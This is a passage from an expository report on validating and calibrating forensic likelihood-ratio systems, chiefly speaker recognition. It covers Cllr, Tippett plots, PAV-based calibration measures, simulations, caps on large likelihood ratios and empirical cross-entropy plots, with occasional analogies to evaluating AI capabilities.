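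Scaling is harder to see when the curves already cross at 1. The curves for the cubed LRs still cross there, and they are shallower than the originals, which Morrison and colleagues describe as a general sign of better performance. The evidence against the cubed LRs is in the tail, where one of the four H2-true cases has an LR of 64 or more. A calibrated system gives an LR that high in at most 1 in 64 H2-true cases. With only four cases, this could be chance. But 50 such LRs in 200 cases would be clear evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated system would be expected to produce at most about three.

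Milder errors are harder to see. Suppose 10 of the 50 same-speaker pairs (20%) get an LR of about 20. If 20 is correct, about 1% of the different-speaker pairs, or 2 of the 200, should get the same LR. If the correct LR is 10, the number should be 4. The difference between two and four pairs is barely visible on a plot and could easily be due to chance.

Morrison's *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (2021) accepts this limitation. Morrison thinks a Cllr above 1 or a Tippett plot would probably be enough to show a court that a system is grossly miscalibrated, and that a practitioner needs no further measure of calibration. Morrison rejects PAV-based measures such as Cllr-cal for this purpose, partly on the basis of simulations. In Morrison's view, the court should instead ask whether the practitioner calibrated the system with an appropriate model and appropriate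 data.

### Validating a system for one case

The 2021 consensus is an attempt to settle how practitioners should do this. It grew out of a two-day meeting at the Netherlands Forensic Institute in September 2019, and has 13 authors and seven further supporters. Participation was by invitation, and the recommendations cover only systems that output numerical LRs. A practitioner who followed them would take these steps:

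1. State H1 and H2 for the case, including the relevant population, which is the group that the unknown speaker would have come from if not the suspect.
2. Describe the conditions of both recordings, such as speaking style, background noise, distance from the microphone, transmission, file compression, length and the time between them.
3. Obtain pairs of recordings from known speakers in that population. In each pair, one recording should resemble the questioned recording and the other the known recording.
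4. Fit the conversion from score to LR on some speakers and test it on others.
5. Report Cllr and a Tippett plot, and stop if they show miscalibration.
6. Run the system on the recordings in the case, and compare the resulting LR with the range on the plot.

The relevant population matters because it determines how typical a voice is. The conditions matter because a system can respond to a telephone line or an echoing room as well as to a voice. If the questioned recording is a noisy phone call and the known recording is a police interview, it would be wrong to test the system on pairs of phone calls, even if those calls were just as noisy.

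In step 4, Morrison and colleagues recommend separating the data by speaker, not just by recording, because a system tested on new recordings of people it has already learned from will look better than it is. When speakers are scarce, a practitioner can use cross-validation, fitting the conversion repeatedly and leaving out different speakers each time. To calculate an LR for a pair of recordings, the practitioner leaves out every comparison involving a speaker in that pair. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* similarly divides 2,287 authors of texts into five batches and rotates them so that no author is used for both calibration and testing in the same run. The AI counterpart would be to keep all versions of a model on the same side of the split, since a new version may behave much like the previous one.

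Under the consensus, any Cllr below 1 means that a system provides useful information, provided it is well calibrated and the validation data match the case. Morrison and colleagues argue that rejecting a system because its LRs tend to be close to 1 would be a fallacy, since several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. They are much stricter about the validation data. A practitioner may rely on an earlier validation if its conditions were similar enough to those of the case, or interpolate between several. Otherwise the practitioner must run a new validation, and should not use the system if suitable data are unavailable. When the data cannot support a defensible number, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) allows the examiner to give the strength of the evidence in words. The examiner must then explain the reasoning and its uncertainty, and must still validate the method under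 conditions close to those of the case.

In a 2017 guideline that Morrison and colleagues cite, Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim proposed a more general protocol for validating LR methods across forensic science. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), part 4 of the international standard ISO 21043, sets requirements for interpreting evidence in all forensic disciplines, whether opinions are based on human judgement or on statistical models. It lists both LRs and categorical opinions, such as a plain statement that two samples match, as types of opinion. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to satisfy the standard with LR methods calibrated and validated under casework conditions. NIST published a framework for forensic validation in December 2025, but left the performance requirements and decision criteria for particular methods to more specific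 standards.

### Two court cases with the wrong recordings

Morrison describes two voice comparison cases in which the data did not fit the conditions of the case. In one, the questioned recording was a mobile phone call in which the speaker was some distance from the phone, and the known recording was a landline call from a highly reverberant place. The practitioner used a system trained on high-quality audio, with no separate calibration stage to correct the scores for the poor quality of the two recordings and the large differences between them.

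In the other case, the speakers had West Yorkshire accents, and the questioned recordings were made covertly in a car, with engine and traffic noise. The calibration data were high-quality recordings of people with standard southern British English accents. Each person was recorded only once, so the same-speaker pairs consisted of different parts of the same recording.

These mismatches could distort the LR in opposite directions. A pronunciation that is common in West Yorkshire is unusual among southern speakers. If southern speakers are the standard, two different people from West Yorkshire could seem very alike, which would make the LR too high. But two parts of one clean recording are more alike than two recordings of the same person on different days. A conversion fitted to such pairs could treat ordinary variation in a person's voice, or traffic noise, as a sign of different speakers,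 which would make the LR too low. A reader can tell from the description of the data that the LR is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Morrison argues that a measure of calibration would not have helped in either case. A critic of an expert's report usually can't calculate one, because they have no access to the software or the data. They can only examine whether the expert's choices were reasonable, and only if the expert described them. Outsiders who read an AI developer's system card are often in the same position.

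A system can also be miscalibrated on purpose. Morrison gives the example of a method that shifts the scores so that 10% of different-speaker pairs score above the neutral value. This may suit investigators screening many voices who can tolerate a 10% false-alarm rate. But it is wrong for evidence in court, because the shift is chosen to produce a particular error rate, not to make the LRs correct.

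### A judgement made before testing

Morrison calls the choice of data a "pre-empirical decision", and the West Yorkshire case shows why. If the practitioner had sincerely believed that clean southern recordings were suitable, the same belief would have guided the choice of validation data. In practice, people often split one collection into a calibration set and a validation set. A conversion fitted to the first set would work well on the second because the two are alike. Cllr would be low, and the curves of the Tippett plot would cross near 1. These results would be accurate for clean southern speech but would not show how well the method works on noisy West Yorkshire speech. Adding more recordings from the same collection would make the figures more precise but would not fix this problem.

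The argument holds only for results on the wrongly chosen data. Other recordings can expose the mistake. In NIST's 2006 evaluation, the test set revealed STBU-1's poor calibration on non-English speech because it included non-English pairs with known answers. Morrison and colleagues recommend that practitioners consult research on how their type of system responds to changes in the data, and use measures of mismatch such as differences in background noise or length. A case LR far outside the range of the Tippett plot is another warning, though an LR inside the range does not prove that the data were right.

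Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) note in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that the field has no clear threshold for how closely data must resemble the case, and no agreed list of the features that must match. Experts have to decide for themselves, and opposing experts can dispute their choices. Suitable data can also be hard to find. If the disputed text is a threat, for example, there may be few comparable texts by known authors. Barlow and colleagues tested two formulas that turn a particular authorship score into an LR without any calibration data. The better one had a lower Cllr than the usual logistic regression in about 45% of tests. An expert using such a formula would still need validation data that resemble the case to show that it works there.

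Morrison and colleagues accept that the choice of data is subjective and want the expert to tell the court so. They see an advantage in choosing the data before seeing the LR, because the expert then has less opportunity to steer the result. An AI evaluator would also have to decide which older models are similar enough to a new one to serve as known cases, and could reduce bias in the same way by choosing them before testing the new model.

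### A validation for a real case

In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) followed the consensus in an Australian English case. The questioned and known recordings were of women calling call centres from mobile phones. The questioned recordings varied in length and came in three file formats, only one of which matched that of the known recordings.

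The researchers used high-quality recordings of 233 women, each recorded on at least two occasions about a week or more apart. They used software to simulate the effects of mobile and landline transmission and of the compression in each file format. Recordings from a woman's first session represented the questioned recording, and those from later sessions represented the known one. The researchers trained the later stages of the system on data from 125 women and used data from the other 108 for calibration and validation, with cross-validation to keep the speakers used for each task separate. Each combination of format and length produced 108 same-speaker LRs and 11,556 different-speaker LRs.

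The researchers ran the same tests on men before testing on women. If the results for men had been poor, the researchers could have changed the system without tuning it to the data meant for the final check. The results were good, so they did not change it. The ranges in the table cover the three formats.

| Speech in the questioned recording | Cllr, women | Cllr, men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.37–0.46 | 0.33–0.38 |
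| 10 seconds | 0.24–0.35 | 0.16–0.25 |
| 30 seconds | 0.12–0.15 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 90 seconds | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 180 seconds | 0.07–0.10 | 0.06–0.08 |

Longer recordings helped greatly at first but hardly at all beyond 90 seconds. In Weber and colleagues' Tippett plots for women, the curves crossed near LR = 1 at every length. With five seconds of speech, the LRs reached the hundreds in both directions. With 30 seconds or more, they reached the thousands in favour of the same speaker and the tens of thousands in favour of different speakers. The researchers treat LRs this large as supported by the validation, as the consensus recommends. This standard is generous for the largest LRs, because there are few data at those values. A calibrated system would give an LR above 1,000 in at most about 11 of the 11,556 different-speaker pairs, and those pairs involve only 108 women.

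The database matched the conditions of the case closely but not perfectly. The lead practitioner judged the database conversations similar enough in style to the calls. The researchers could average seven known recordings in the case but only two for most women in the database, so they expected the system to perform somewhat worse in validation than in the case.

Weber and colleagues also ran the system on a benchmark based on another case, in which the questioned recording is a landline call with background voices and the known recording is an interview in an echoing room. Cllr was 0.208 for male speakers with 46 seconds of questioned speech, compared with between 0.057 and 0.118 for men with 45 seconds under the conditions of the new case. The researchers attribute the difference to the benchmark's poorer recordings. A laboratory that used either case's figure for the other would have misstated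 Cllr by a factor of roughly two to four.

*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Sigona and Grimaldi, 2023) tested four systems on the same benchmark, all built around one neural network. The benchmark has 61 test speakers, who provide 111 same-speaker and 9,720 different-speaker comparisons. It also includes training recordings of other people made under the same conditions. The first system did not use these recordings and had a Cllr of 0.258. The fourth adjusted its description of each voice by comparing it with the 100 most similar training recordings, and had a Cllr of 0.089. Most of the gain was in discrimination, since Cllr-min fell from 0.189 to 0.065. Data that resemble the case can therefore be used to improve a system as well as to test it.

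However, the fourth system was much less consistent. Sigona and Grimaldi measured how far the LR moved when they compared a questioned recording with different recordings of the same known person. Their 95% interval was a factor of about 7 in either direction for the first system and about 340 for the fourth. The interval naturally widens somewhat when LRs lie further from 1, but a suspect's LR could still depend heavily on which recording the police had. Sigona and Grimaldi also warn that their results do not carry over to other populations and conditions.

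In *Validation of an embedding-based forensic voice comparison system using short speech samples*, Wang, Zhang and Chan (2026) tested the same type of network on 90 Cantonese and 90 Mandarin speakers, varying the length of the speech and the amount of calibration data. Some variation remains even among speakers recorded under the same conditions. *CoLMbo-SV* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hughes and colleagues, who found that a forensic system with strong overall results had a much worse Cllr for a minority of speakers. Matching the test population and recordings to the case does not show whether the suspect belongs to that minority.

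## Simulations with known answers and the dispute over measuring calibration

Researchers may know whether two real voice recordings come from the same speaker, but nobody knows the correct LR for the pair. A validation study can therefore estimate how well calibrated a system is, but it has no correct LRs to check that estimate against. In a simulation, a researcher chooses the distributions that generate the scores, and so can calculate the correct LR for every score. Forensic statisticians have used simulations to test measures of calibration, and they disagree about whether the usual measures work on the small data sets of real cases.

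### A conversion with two adjustable numbers

Morrison gives a simple example with invented scores. In H1-true cases the scores follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a mean of 6. In H2-true cases the mean is 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The LR for a score is the height of the first curve at that point divided by the height of the second. Because the curves are equally wide, the logarithm of this ratio is a straight line:

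ln LR = a + b × score

The slope b, the difference between the means divided by the variance, is 3. The intercept a is −b times the midpoint of the means, or −3 × 4.5 = −13.5. A score of 4.5, halfway between the means, therefore has an LR of 1. A score of 5.5 has an LR of about 20, and a score of 6 has an LR of 90.

Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. With real scores, they estimate the two means and the shared variance from calibration data. Logistic regression, the method behind STBU's calibration, also fits a straight line, but uses the slope and intercept that give the lowest Cllr on the calibration data. Forensic scientists usually prefer it because it works better on scores that are not bell-shaped. When the scores are close to bell-shaped, the two methods perform about equally well. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer compared them on 25 combinations of recording lengths.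 The average Cllr was 0.375 with linear discriminant analysis and 0.376 with logistic regression, and the average Cllr-min was 0.370.

The main advantage of both methods is that they require estimating only two numbers. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence* (2018), describe a typical voice comparison model that requires estimating 85,988. Data are seldom sufficient to estimate so many accurately, so they treat the model's output as a score and use a much simpler second model to convert it into a likelihood ratio.

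Some forensic scientists object to converting certain scores to LRs at all. Morrison, for example, holds that the LR will not be meaningful unless the score reflects how typical a sample is as well as how similar two samples are. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) ranks the main types of LR system by their expected performance under strictly proper scoring rules. Systems that model the measurements directly do best, and those that first reduce them to a similarity score do worse but are easier to build. Vergeer argues that even the weakest type is better than relying on the prior odds alone. The analysis assumes that every system is well calibrated, which makes checking calibration more important. A pass rate on an AI test discards most of what happened during the test, but by Vergeer's reasoning it could still be useful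 evidence if the LRs calculated from it were calibrated.

### The Gaussian rule

The line in Morrison's example moves the mean for H2-true cases from 3 to −4.5 and the mean for H1-true cases from 6 to +4.5. The standard deviation becomes 3 and the variance 9, so each mean is half the variance away from zero. Noé and colleagues restate this theorem, and van Leeuwen and Brümmer derive it from the definition of calibration. If x is the natural logarithm of a calibrated LR, each value of x must be e^x times as common under H1 as under H2, so multiplying the H2 curve by e^x must give the H1 curve.

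1. Suppose that the H2 curve is Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Its height at x is then proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2v).
2. Multiplying by e^x adds x to the exponent. Completing the square turns the new exponent into −(x − (m + v))²/2v + (m + v/2).
3. The first term describes a Gaussian curve with the same variance, v, and a mean of m + v. The second term does not depend on x and only multiplies the curve by a constant.
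4. The area under the H1 curve must be 1, so that constant must be 1. This requires m + v/2 = 0, or m = −v/2.
5. The mean under H1 is therefore −v/2 + v, or +v/2.

If a researcher applies the conversion again to LRs that are already calibrated, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so the LRs do not change.

The rule leaves only the standard deviation free, and this determines how strong the evidence usually is. *Bi-Gaussianized calibration of likelihood ratios* (Morrison, 2024) illustrates this with four perfectly calibrated systems. The two middle columns of the table follow from the rule.

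| Standard deviation of ln LR | Median LR when H1 is true | Misleading LRs | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 31% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 16% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 90 | 7% | 0.24 |
| 4 | about 3,000 | 2% | 0.09 |

(The second system is the one with a Cllr of about 0.51 in the earlier sections. Morrison's figure is slightly higher, apparently because it comes from an approximate formula.)

The LRs from all four systems correctly represent the strength of the evidence, but the first system's are nearly useless. If H1 is true, the first system's median LR would raise a reader's probability for H1 from 1% to only 1.6%, while the third system's would raise it to 48%.

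Real scores often violate the assumption of two equally wide bell curves, and a linear transformation cannot change the shape of a distribution. In the 2024 paper, Morrison proposes a nonlinear transformation that makes the overall distribution of scores match that of a perfectly calibrated Gaussian system with the same Cllr. On a set of voice comparisons, the new method and logistic regression had almost the same Cllr, about 0.17. Morrison considers the new method better because its LRs are distributed more like those of the perfectly calibrated system. However, many other distributions also satisfy the definition of calibration, and Morrison acknowledges that the Gaussian target does not represent the true LRs. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method's LRs are more accurate.

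### Three ways to measure miscalibration

The most direct check of calibration is to count how often a given LR occurs under each hypothesis, as in the first section's example, where a reported LR of 20 should have been 5. This requires many cases with the same LR, but most systems produce a different LR in almost every case, so researchers have to pool the cases in some way.

One old way to check calibration is to average the LRs in H2-true cases, because the average should be 1 if the system is calibrated. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, explain that the average can change dramatically depending on whether the sample includes a few very large LRs. In Morrison's example, half of the average comes from LRs above 90, which occur in only 0.13% of H2-true cases. A test with 1,000 H2-true cases would contain one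 or two of these LRs, or none.

Vergeer, van Schaik and Sjerps (2021), in *Measuring calibration of likelihood-ratio systems*, compared this check with three other measures on simulated Gaussian log LRs. Some of the simulated systems were perfectly calibrated. Others produced LRs that were all too large, all too small, too extreme or too weak. The researchers also added one extremely misleading LR to a calibrated set. They wanted a measure that could tell good systems from bad ones and that gave similar values for all calibrated systems, so that users would know what value to expect. The average LR and the share of misleading LRs stronger than 2 often failed. Cllr-cal, the part of Cllr that the PAV algorithm attributes to calibration, did better. A new measure, devPAV, did at least as well as the existing ones in almost all conditions. The researchers recommended using both Cllr-cal and devPAV,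 but preferred devPAV.

devPAV measures how far PAV moves the LRs. The researcher plots the base-10 logarithm of each LR on the horizontal axis and its recalibrated value on the vertical axis. If the system were perfectly calibrated, the points would in theory lie on the diagonal. devPAV is the average vertical distance between the plotted line and the diagonal, from the lowest LR in an H1-true case to the highest LR in an H2-true case. Beyond those limits, PAV gives LRs of 0 or infinity.

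For the eight invented LRs in the section on speaker recognition, this range runs from 0.5 to 4, and PAV assigns an LR of 1 throughout. The average distance is 0.25, or a factor of 1.8. Cubing the LRs triples the distance to 0.75, a factor of 5.7. These factors are easier to interpret than a Cllr-cal of 0.33 or 0.90, but they depend on only two of the eight cases, because the other six are outside the range.

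Hannig and Iyer wanted to know how far a reported LR of a given size might overstate or understate the evidence, and how certain the answer is. They divide the LRs into intervals, such as 10 to 100. If a system is calibrated, the share of H1-true cases that fall in an interval equals the share of H2-true cases that do, multiplied by the average LR of those H2-true cases. Suppose 2% of H2-true cases fall between 10 and 100, with an average LR of 30. Then 60% of H1-true cases should fall there too. If only 6% do, the system overstates the evidence in that interval by a factor of ten.

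The researchers plot this discrepancy for each interval with a 95% confidence band. They calculate the band using generalised fiducial inference, which describes the uncertainty in an estimate without requiring a prior. A narrow band around zero is good evidence of calibration, while a wide band means the data are inconclusive. A single value of Cllr-cal or devPAV cannot be used to distinguish between these cases.

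One example is a system for comparing car paint, developed with samples from 36 cars. It ranked pairs very well, giving a randomly chosen same-source pair a higher LR than a randomly chosen different-source pair about 98% of the time. But when it reported an LR of 12,000, it was probably overstating the evidence by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. Its developers had multiplied the LRs from seven chemical measurements, which is correct only if the measurements are independent. This is a likely cause of the error, since all seven were ratios to the same compound. A system for comparing inks was much better calibrated, although it ranked pairs slightly less well.

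Hannig and Iyer also tested their bands on simulated data. With 100 H1-true and 5,000 H2-true cases and correct LRs, the band covering the whole range included zero discrepancy in 96% of simulations, close to the intended 95%. When they calculated the LRs from badly fitting bell curves instead, the band detected the problem in 74% of simulations. With 100,000 cases of each kind, it detected the problem essentially every time. An evaluator with few cases could therefore easily miss miscalibration.

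### Morrison's simulations

Morrison argued in 2021 that Cllr-cal and devPAV have the opposite fault, because they indicate miscalibration that isn't there. The main simulation used the scores with means of 3 and 6. Each run had four steps:

1. Draw 50 H1-true and 1,225 H2-true scores as calibration data. This is roughly what 50 speakers would provide, since they form 1,225 different pairs.
2. Draw the same numbers of new scores as validation data.
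3. Fit a straight line to the calibration data, use it to convert the validation scores to LRs, and calculate Cllr.
4. Recalibrate those LRs with PAV, using the true answers for the validation data, and calculate Cllr-min.

Morrison carried out 10,000 runs. The true Cllr, calculated from a million further scores and the exact distributions, was 0.240. The Cllrs from step 3 were centred close to this value, so the straight line worked as intended. Cllr-min tended to be substantially lower, so Cllr-cal was well above zero even though the systems had almost nothing wrong with them. PAV can't have found better LRs, because the LRs from the exact distributions are the best possible on average.

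This happens because PAV overfits small samples. In a typical run, about 20 of the 50 H1-true scores are higher than every H2-true score. PAV gives these scores an infinite LR, which removes their penalty. Their correct LRs are large but finite, starting at roughly 200, because another sample would contain a few H2-true scores in the same region. When Morrison replaced PAV in step 4 with a second straight line, fitted by linear discriminant analysis, the differences were spread almost evenly around zero.

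In a second version of the simulation, the H1-true scores had a long tail towards low values, which Morrison has also seen in real data. The true Cllr was 0.461. A straight line no longer fitted well, so the systems were somewhat miscalibrated and the Cllrs from step 3 were usually above the true value. Cllr-min again tended to be below the true value, which made the miscalibration look worse than it was.

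Morrison then repeated part of the study by Vergeer and colleagues, using only perfectly calibrated systems. Their true Cllrs ranged from 0.710 down to 0.007, and the samples contained 50, 100 or 300 H1-true cases. A stable measure would have had about the same typical value for all the systems, but the median Cllr-cal varied 27-fold and the median devPAV varied 5-fold. Cllr-cal fell as the evidence became stronger, whereas devPAV rose, perhaps because fewer cases remained in the range where PAV gives finite LRs. Morrison concedes that the strongest system was rather extreme, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair.

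### How far the objection reaches

Morrison's objection applies only to systems that a practitioner has already calibrated with a simple model and intends to use in a case, not to uncalibrated systems, research and development, or the choice between several systems. The problem shrinks as data sets grow, but data sets that match a particular case are usually small.

The argument is convincing within these limits. With 50 H1-true cases, an evaluator should expect a modest Cllr-cal from a good system. But the simulations don't show that a large Cllr-cal is meaningless. In every run, the calibration and validation data came from the same distributions, so only chance and a badly fitting line could cause errors. STBU-1's Cllr-cal of 0.622 on non-English speech arose because the conditions had changed, and it was far too large to attribute to PAV. An evaluator could tell the two situations apart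 by simulating perfectly calibrated systems with the same number of cases and checking whether the observed Cllr-cal is higher than theirs. Vergeer and colleagues similarly wanted a stable measure so that they could define a typical range for calibrated systems.

They do not appear to have published a direct reply to Morrison. The closest thing to one is Klomp's *Consistency Metrics for LR-Systems* (2024), a Delft master's thesis written with the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where Vergeer works. Klomp compared Cllr-cal, devPAV and a measure derived from Hannig and Iyer's method on several data sets, without assuming that the log LRs were Gaussian. Cllr-cal was best at telling calibrated systems from miscalibrated ones, but its value varied among calibrated systems. devPAV was more consistent across data sets and sample sizes. The third measure performed much like devPAV but did not work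 on small data sets. These results support Morrison's finding that Cllr-cal is the less stable of the two PAV-based measures, but also suggest that it is useful for detecting miscalibration.

The dispute remains unsettled in practice. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Assessing LR system performance*, the documentation for its software, lists both Cllr-cal and devPAV among measures that people typically use to judge whether a system is good enough for casework, which is the use Morrison objects to. A reasonable compromise would be to report either measure only with the number of cases and the range expected from a calibrated system. The value alone would mean very little for AI capability tests, where an evaluator may have far fewer than 50 models known to have the capability.

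### Why large likelihood ratios need a cap

None of these measures can check the largest LRs. The line in Morrison's example continues indefinitely, so a score of 12 would produce an LR of about six billion. But the highest score in a calibration set of that size would rarely exceed 9, so the data cannot show whether the line still holds at 12. Hannig and Iyer's plots stop where the data end. The plot for one glass comparison system, tested on 200 glass objects, ends at an LR of 1,000.

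Larger tests help, but checking very large LRs takes many cases. A calibrated system gives an LR of 10,000 or more in at most 1 in 10,000 H2-true cases. A test with 1,225 H2-true cases would probably produce no LR that large, even if such LRs were three times as common as calibration allows. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would need about 30,000 independent H2-true cases with no LR that large.

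Forensic scientists therefore often limit the LRs they report. One approach is the empirical lower and upper bound (ELUB) method, which Vergeer and colleagues published in 2016. Morrison and Poh explain that the method places each limit at the point where one additional misleading LR would make the system worse for decisions than always reporting an LR of 1.

If a user acts only when the LR is at least 500, a system's expected loss is its miss rate plus 500 times its false-alarm rate, on a scale where never acting has a loss of 1. If 70% of H1-true LRs and none of 1,000 H2-true LRs reach 500, the loss is 0.3. Adding one imaginary H2-true case above 500 raises the loss to about 0.8, so using the system is still better than never acting. If the share of H1-true LRs above the threshold stays at 70%, the same addition would raise the loss to about 1.1 for a user who needs an LR of at least 800,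 which is worse than never acting. The two options are equally good at a threshold of about 700, so the practitioner would report any higher LR as 700.

In the 2024 paper, Morrison applied the new calibration method to glass comparisons with 320 same-source and 51,040 different-source pairs, and the largest LR was about 10^15. Using the ELUB method on the same data, Vergeer and colleagues had limited the LRs to between about 1/316 and 34,000. Klomp gives a simpler rule, in which the upper limit is the number of H2-true cases and the lower limit is 1 divided by the number of H1-true cases. For the glass data, this gives similar limits of 1/320 and 51,040. Even these limits may be too wide, because all of the pairs come from only 320 pieces of glass and are not independent.

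The ELUB method leaves every LR inside the limits unchanged, although a small sample makes those LRs uncertain too. Morrison and Poh's alternative, shrinkage, moves all LRs towards 1, and more strongly when data are scarce. One version flattens the fitted logistic regression line by adding a few artificial cases before fitting, divided evenly between the hypotheses at every score. But strong shrinkage raises Cllr, and someone has to decide how much to apply.

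A cap would severely restrict what an AI developer could report. Suppose a developer has 20 models known to lack a capability and five known to have it. Under the simpler rule, no test result could have an LR above 20 or below 1/5. A reader who initially gave a new model a 1% chance of having the capability could raise that to 17% at most. One who started at 10% could not go below about 2%, however badly the model performed. The lower limit depends only on the number of capable models, so a developer that wants to rule out a capability would need more models known to have it.

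## What result is good enough: 136 forensic systems and a glass comparison system

A laboratory that has measured its system's Cllr still has to decide whether the result is good enough for casework. The scale's only reference points are 0 for a perfect system and 1 for an uninformative one. In *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024) collected published results to find out what values laboratories should expect. They note that many researchers struggle to say whether a value such as 0.3 is good, and conclude that the literature does not yet support a general standard.

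### Cllr values in the forensic literature

The researchers searched for English-language publications on automated or partly automated LR systems from April 2006, when Brümmer and du Preez published their paper on Cllr, to October 2022. They found 136, of which 80 gave a Cllr or a plot from which it could be read. Of those 80, 45 also gave a Cllr-min. In two-thirds of the 136 publications, therefore, a reader cannot tell how much of the loss comes from discrimination and how much from calibration.

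The use of Cllr varies greatly between fields. It appears in 93% of the publications on speaker recognition, 81% of those on materials such as glass and paint, half of those on fingermarks, and none of the 21 on DNA analysis. Van Lierop and colleagues suggest two reasons for its absence from the DNA publications. With clean, plentiful DNA, almost every LR is extremely large or extremely small, so Cllr is close to zero and not very informative. The field also has its own customs, such as reporting the rate of misleading LRs, which newcomers tend to follow. The researchers found no measure in the DNA literature that specifically tests calibration.

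From the 80 publications, they selected 95 Cllr values that came from conditions close to casework. Their text gives ranges of 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and 0.12 to 1.662 for face comparison. The lower ends do not match their appendix, where 0.0002 belongs to a car paint system, the lowest value for speaker recognition is 0.009, and one face comparison system has a value of 0.00177. Either way, the values in both fields run from nearly perfect to useless or worse. A faint pattern appears across fields, with most values for materials below 0.4 and those for signatures clustered around 0.6.

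The appendix shows how much a Cllr value depends on the test data. One publication on face comparison used the yearly proficiency tests of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. Its best Cllr was 0.12 on the 2011 test, 1.05 on the 2012 test and 1.662 on the 2020 test. A second publication had values of 0.43 for 2011 and 1.23 for 2012. The results differed far more between years than between publications. A Cllr of 0.5 could therefore be impressive on a hard test and poor on an easy one.

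The published values probably also make the systems look somewhat better than they are. When a publication tested several models on the same data, van Lierop and colleagues kept the best one, and they had to judge which conditions resembled casework. Some data sets are tiny. One speaker recognition value, 0.03, comes from a database of 23 speakers.

### The case for shared benchmarks

Van Lierop and colleagues ask forensic scientists to test their systems on shared public data sets with a fixed procedure, as machine learning researchers do. Speaker recognition already has such a benchmark, the one with 61 test speakers on which Sigona and Grimaldi reached a Cllr of 0.089. Six publications in the appendix report both Cllr and Cllr-min on this benchmark, with Cllrs from 0.208 to 0.674.

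The two worst systems have similar Cllrs but need different fixes. One has a Cllr of 0.593 and a Cllr-min of 0.198, so two-thirds of its loss comes from calibration, and a better conversion from score to LR might remove most of it. The other has a Cllr of 0.674 and a Cllr-min of 0.658, so its calibration is nearly as good as it could be, and only a better way of comparing voices would help.

A benchmark can show which of two systems is better under the benchmark's conditions, but not whether the better one is good enough for a case with much worse recordings. AI evaluators could also compare their methods if they shared a set of models with known capabilities, but the comparison would not show whether the best method is good enough for a new model that differs from those in the set.

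### Performance at other prior odds

Whether a system is good enough also depends on who uses it. Cllr is the average penalty for a user who starts at even odds, and the penalty can look very different for a user who starts elsewhere. Ramos and colleagues designed the empirical cross-entropy (ECE) plot to show this. For prior odds O, the formula is:

ECE = P(H1) × [mean of log2(1 + 1/(LR × O)) over H1-true cases] + P(H2) × [mean of log2(1 + LR × O) over H2-true cases]

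The result is the average amount of information, in bits, that the user still lacks after taking the LR into account. The horizontal axis of the plot is the logarithm of the prior odds, and the plot has three curves:

- the ECE of the system's LRs
- the ECE of the same LRs after PAV recalibration, which shows the loss from poor discrimination
- the ECE of a neutral system that always outputs an LR of 1

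The neutral curve peaks at 1 bit for even odds and falls on both sides, because a user who is already nearly certain has little left to learn. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000 it is 0.011 bits. Wherever the system's curve is above the neutral curve, users would do better on average to ignore the system. Experts usually don't know the prior odds of the people they report to, so Ramos and colleagues recommend that a laboratory accept a system only if its curve is below the neutral curve at all prior odds.

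### A glass system that fails at low prior odds

A recent system for comparing glass has an excellent Cllr but does not meet this condition. The system, described in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026), models how measurements of 18 elements vary within and between 1,053 glass panels from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Vergeer trained the model as a neural network to minimise Cllr directly, whereas statisticians usually fit such models to describe the data as closely as possible.

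Vergeer randomly divided the panels into three sets of 351, one each for training the network, choosing its best version and testing it, and repeated the whole process 21 times. In the median run, Cllr on the test set was 0.0225. Calibration accounted for 0.007 of this, or about 30%. Few of the Cllr values that van Lierop and colleagues collected are lower than 0.0225. But the ECE plot for this run shows that the system did worse than the neutral system when the log prior odds were −3 or less.

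Vergeer uses base-10 logarithms, as Ramos and colleagues do for prior odds, so −3 means odds of 1 to 1,000. With natural logarithms it would mean about 1 to 20, and the system would fail a much larger group of users. Vergeer traces the failure to the largest LRs, which were badly miscalibrated because the system strongly supported a common source for a few pairs of fragments from different panels.

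An invented system with a similar Cllr shows how this happens. It outputs an LR of 100,000 in every H1-true case and in 2 of every 1,000 H2-true cases, and 1/100,000 in the remaining H2-true cases. The correct LR for the high output is 1/0.002, or 500. The table gives the ECE in bits before and after this correction.

| Prior odds | Always LR = 1 | LRs as reported | High LR corrected to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
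| 1 to 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0166 | 0.0104 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.0801 | 0.0198 | 0.0077 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.0114 | 0.0133 | 0.0028 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0069 | 0.0006 |

At even prior odds, the error hardly matters. The user's probability for H1 rises to more than 99% with either the reported or the corrected LR, and correcting the LR improves Cllr by only 0.006. A user who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 also reaches 99% with the reported LR, but should reach only 33%. For that user, the system is worse than no system, although the corrected LRs would be useful at all the prior odds in the table.

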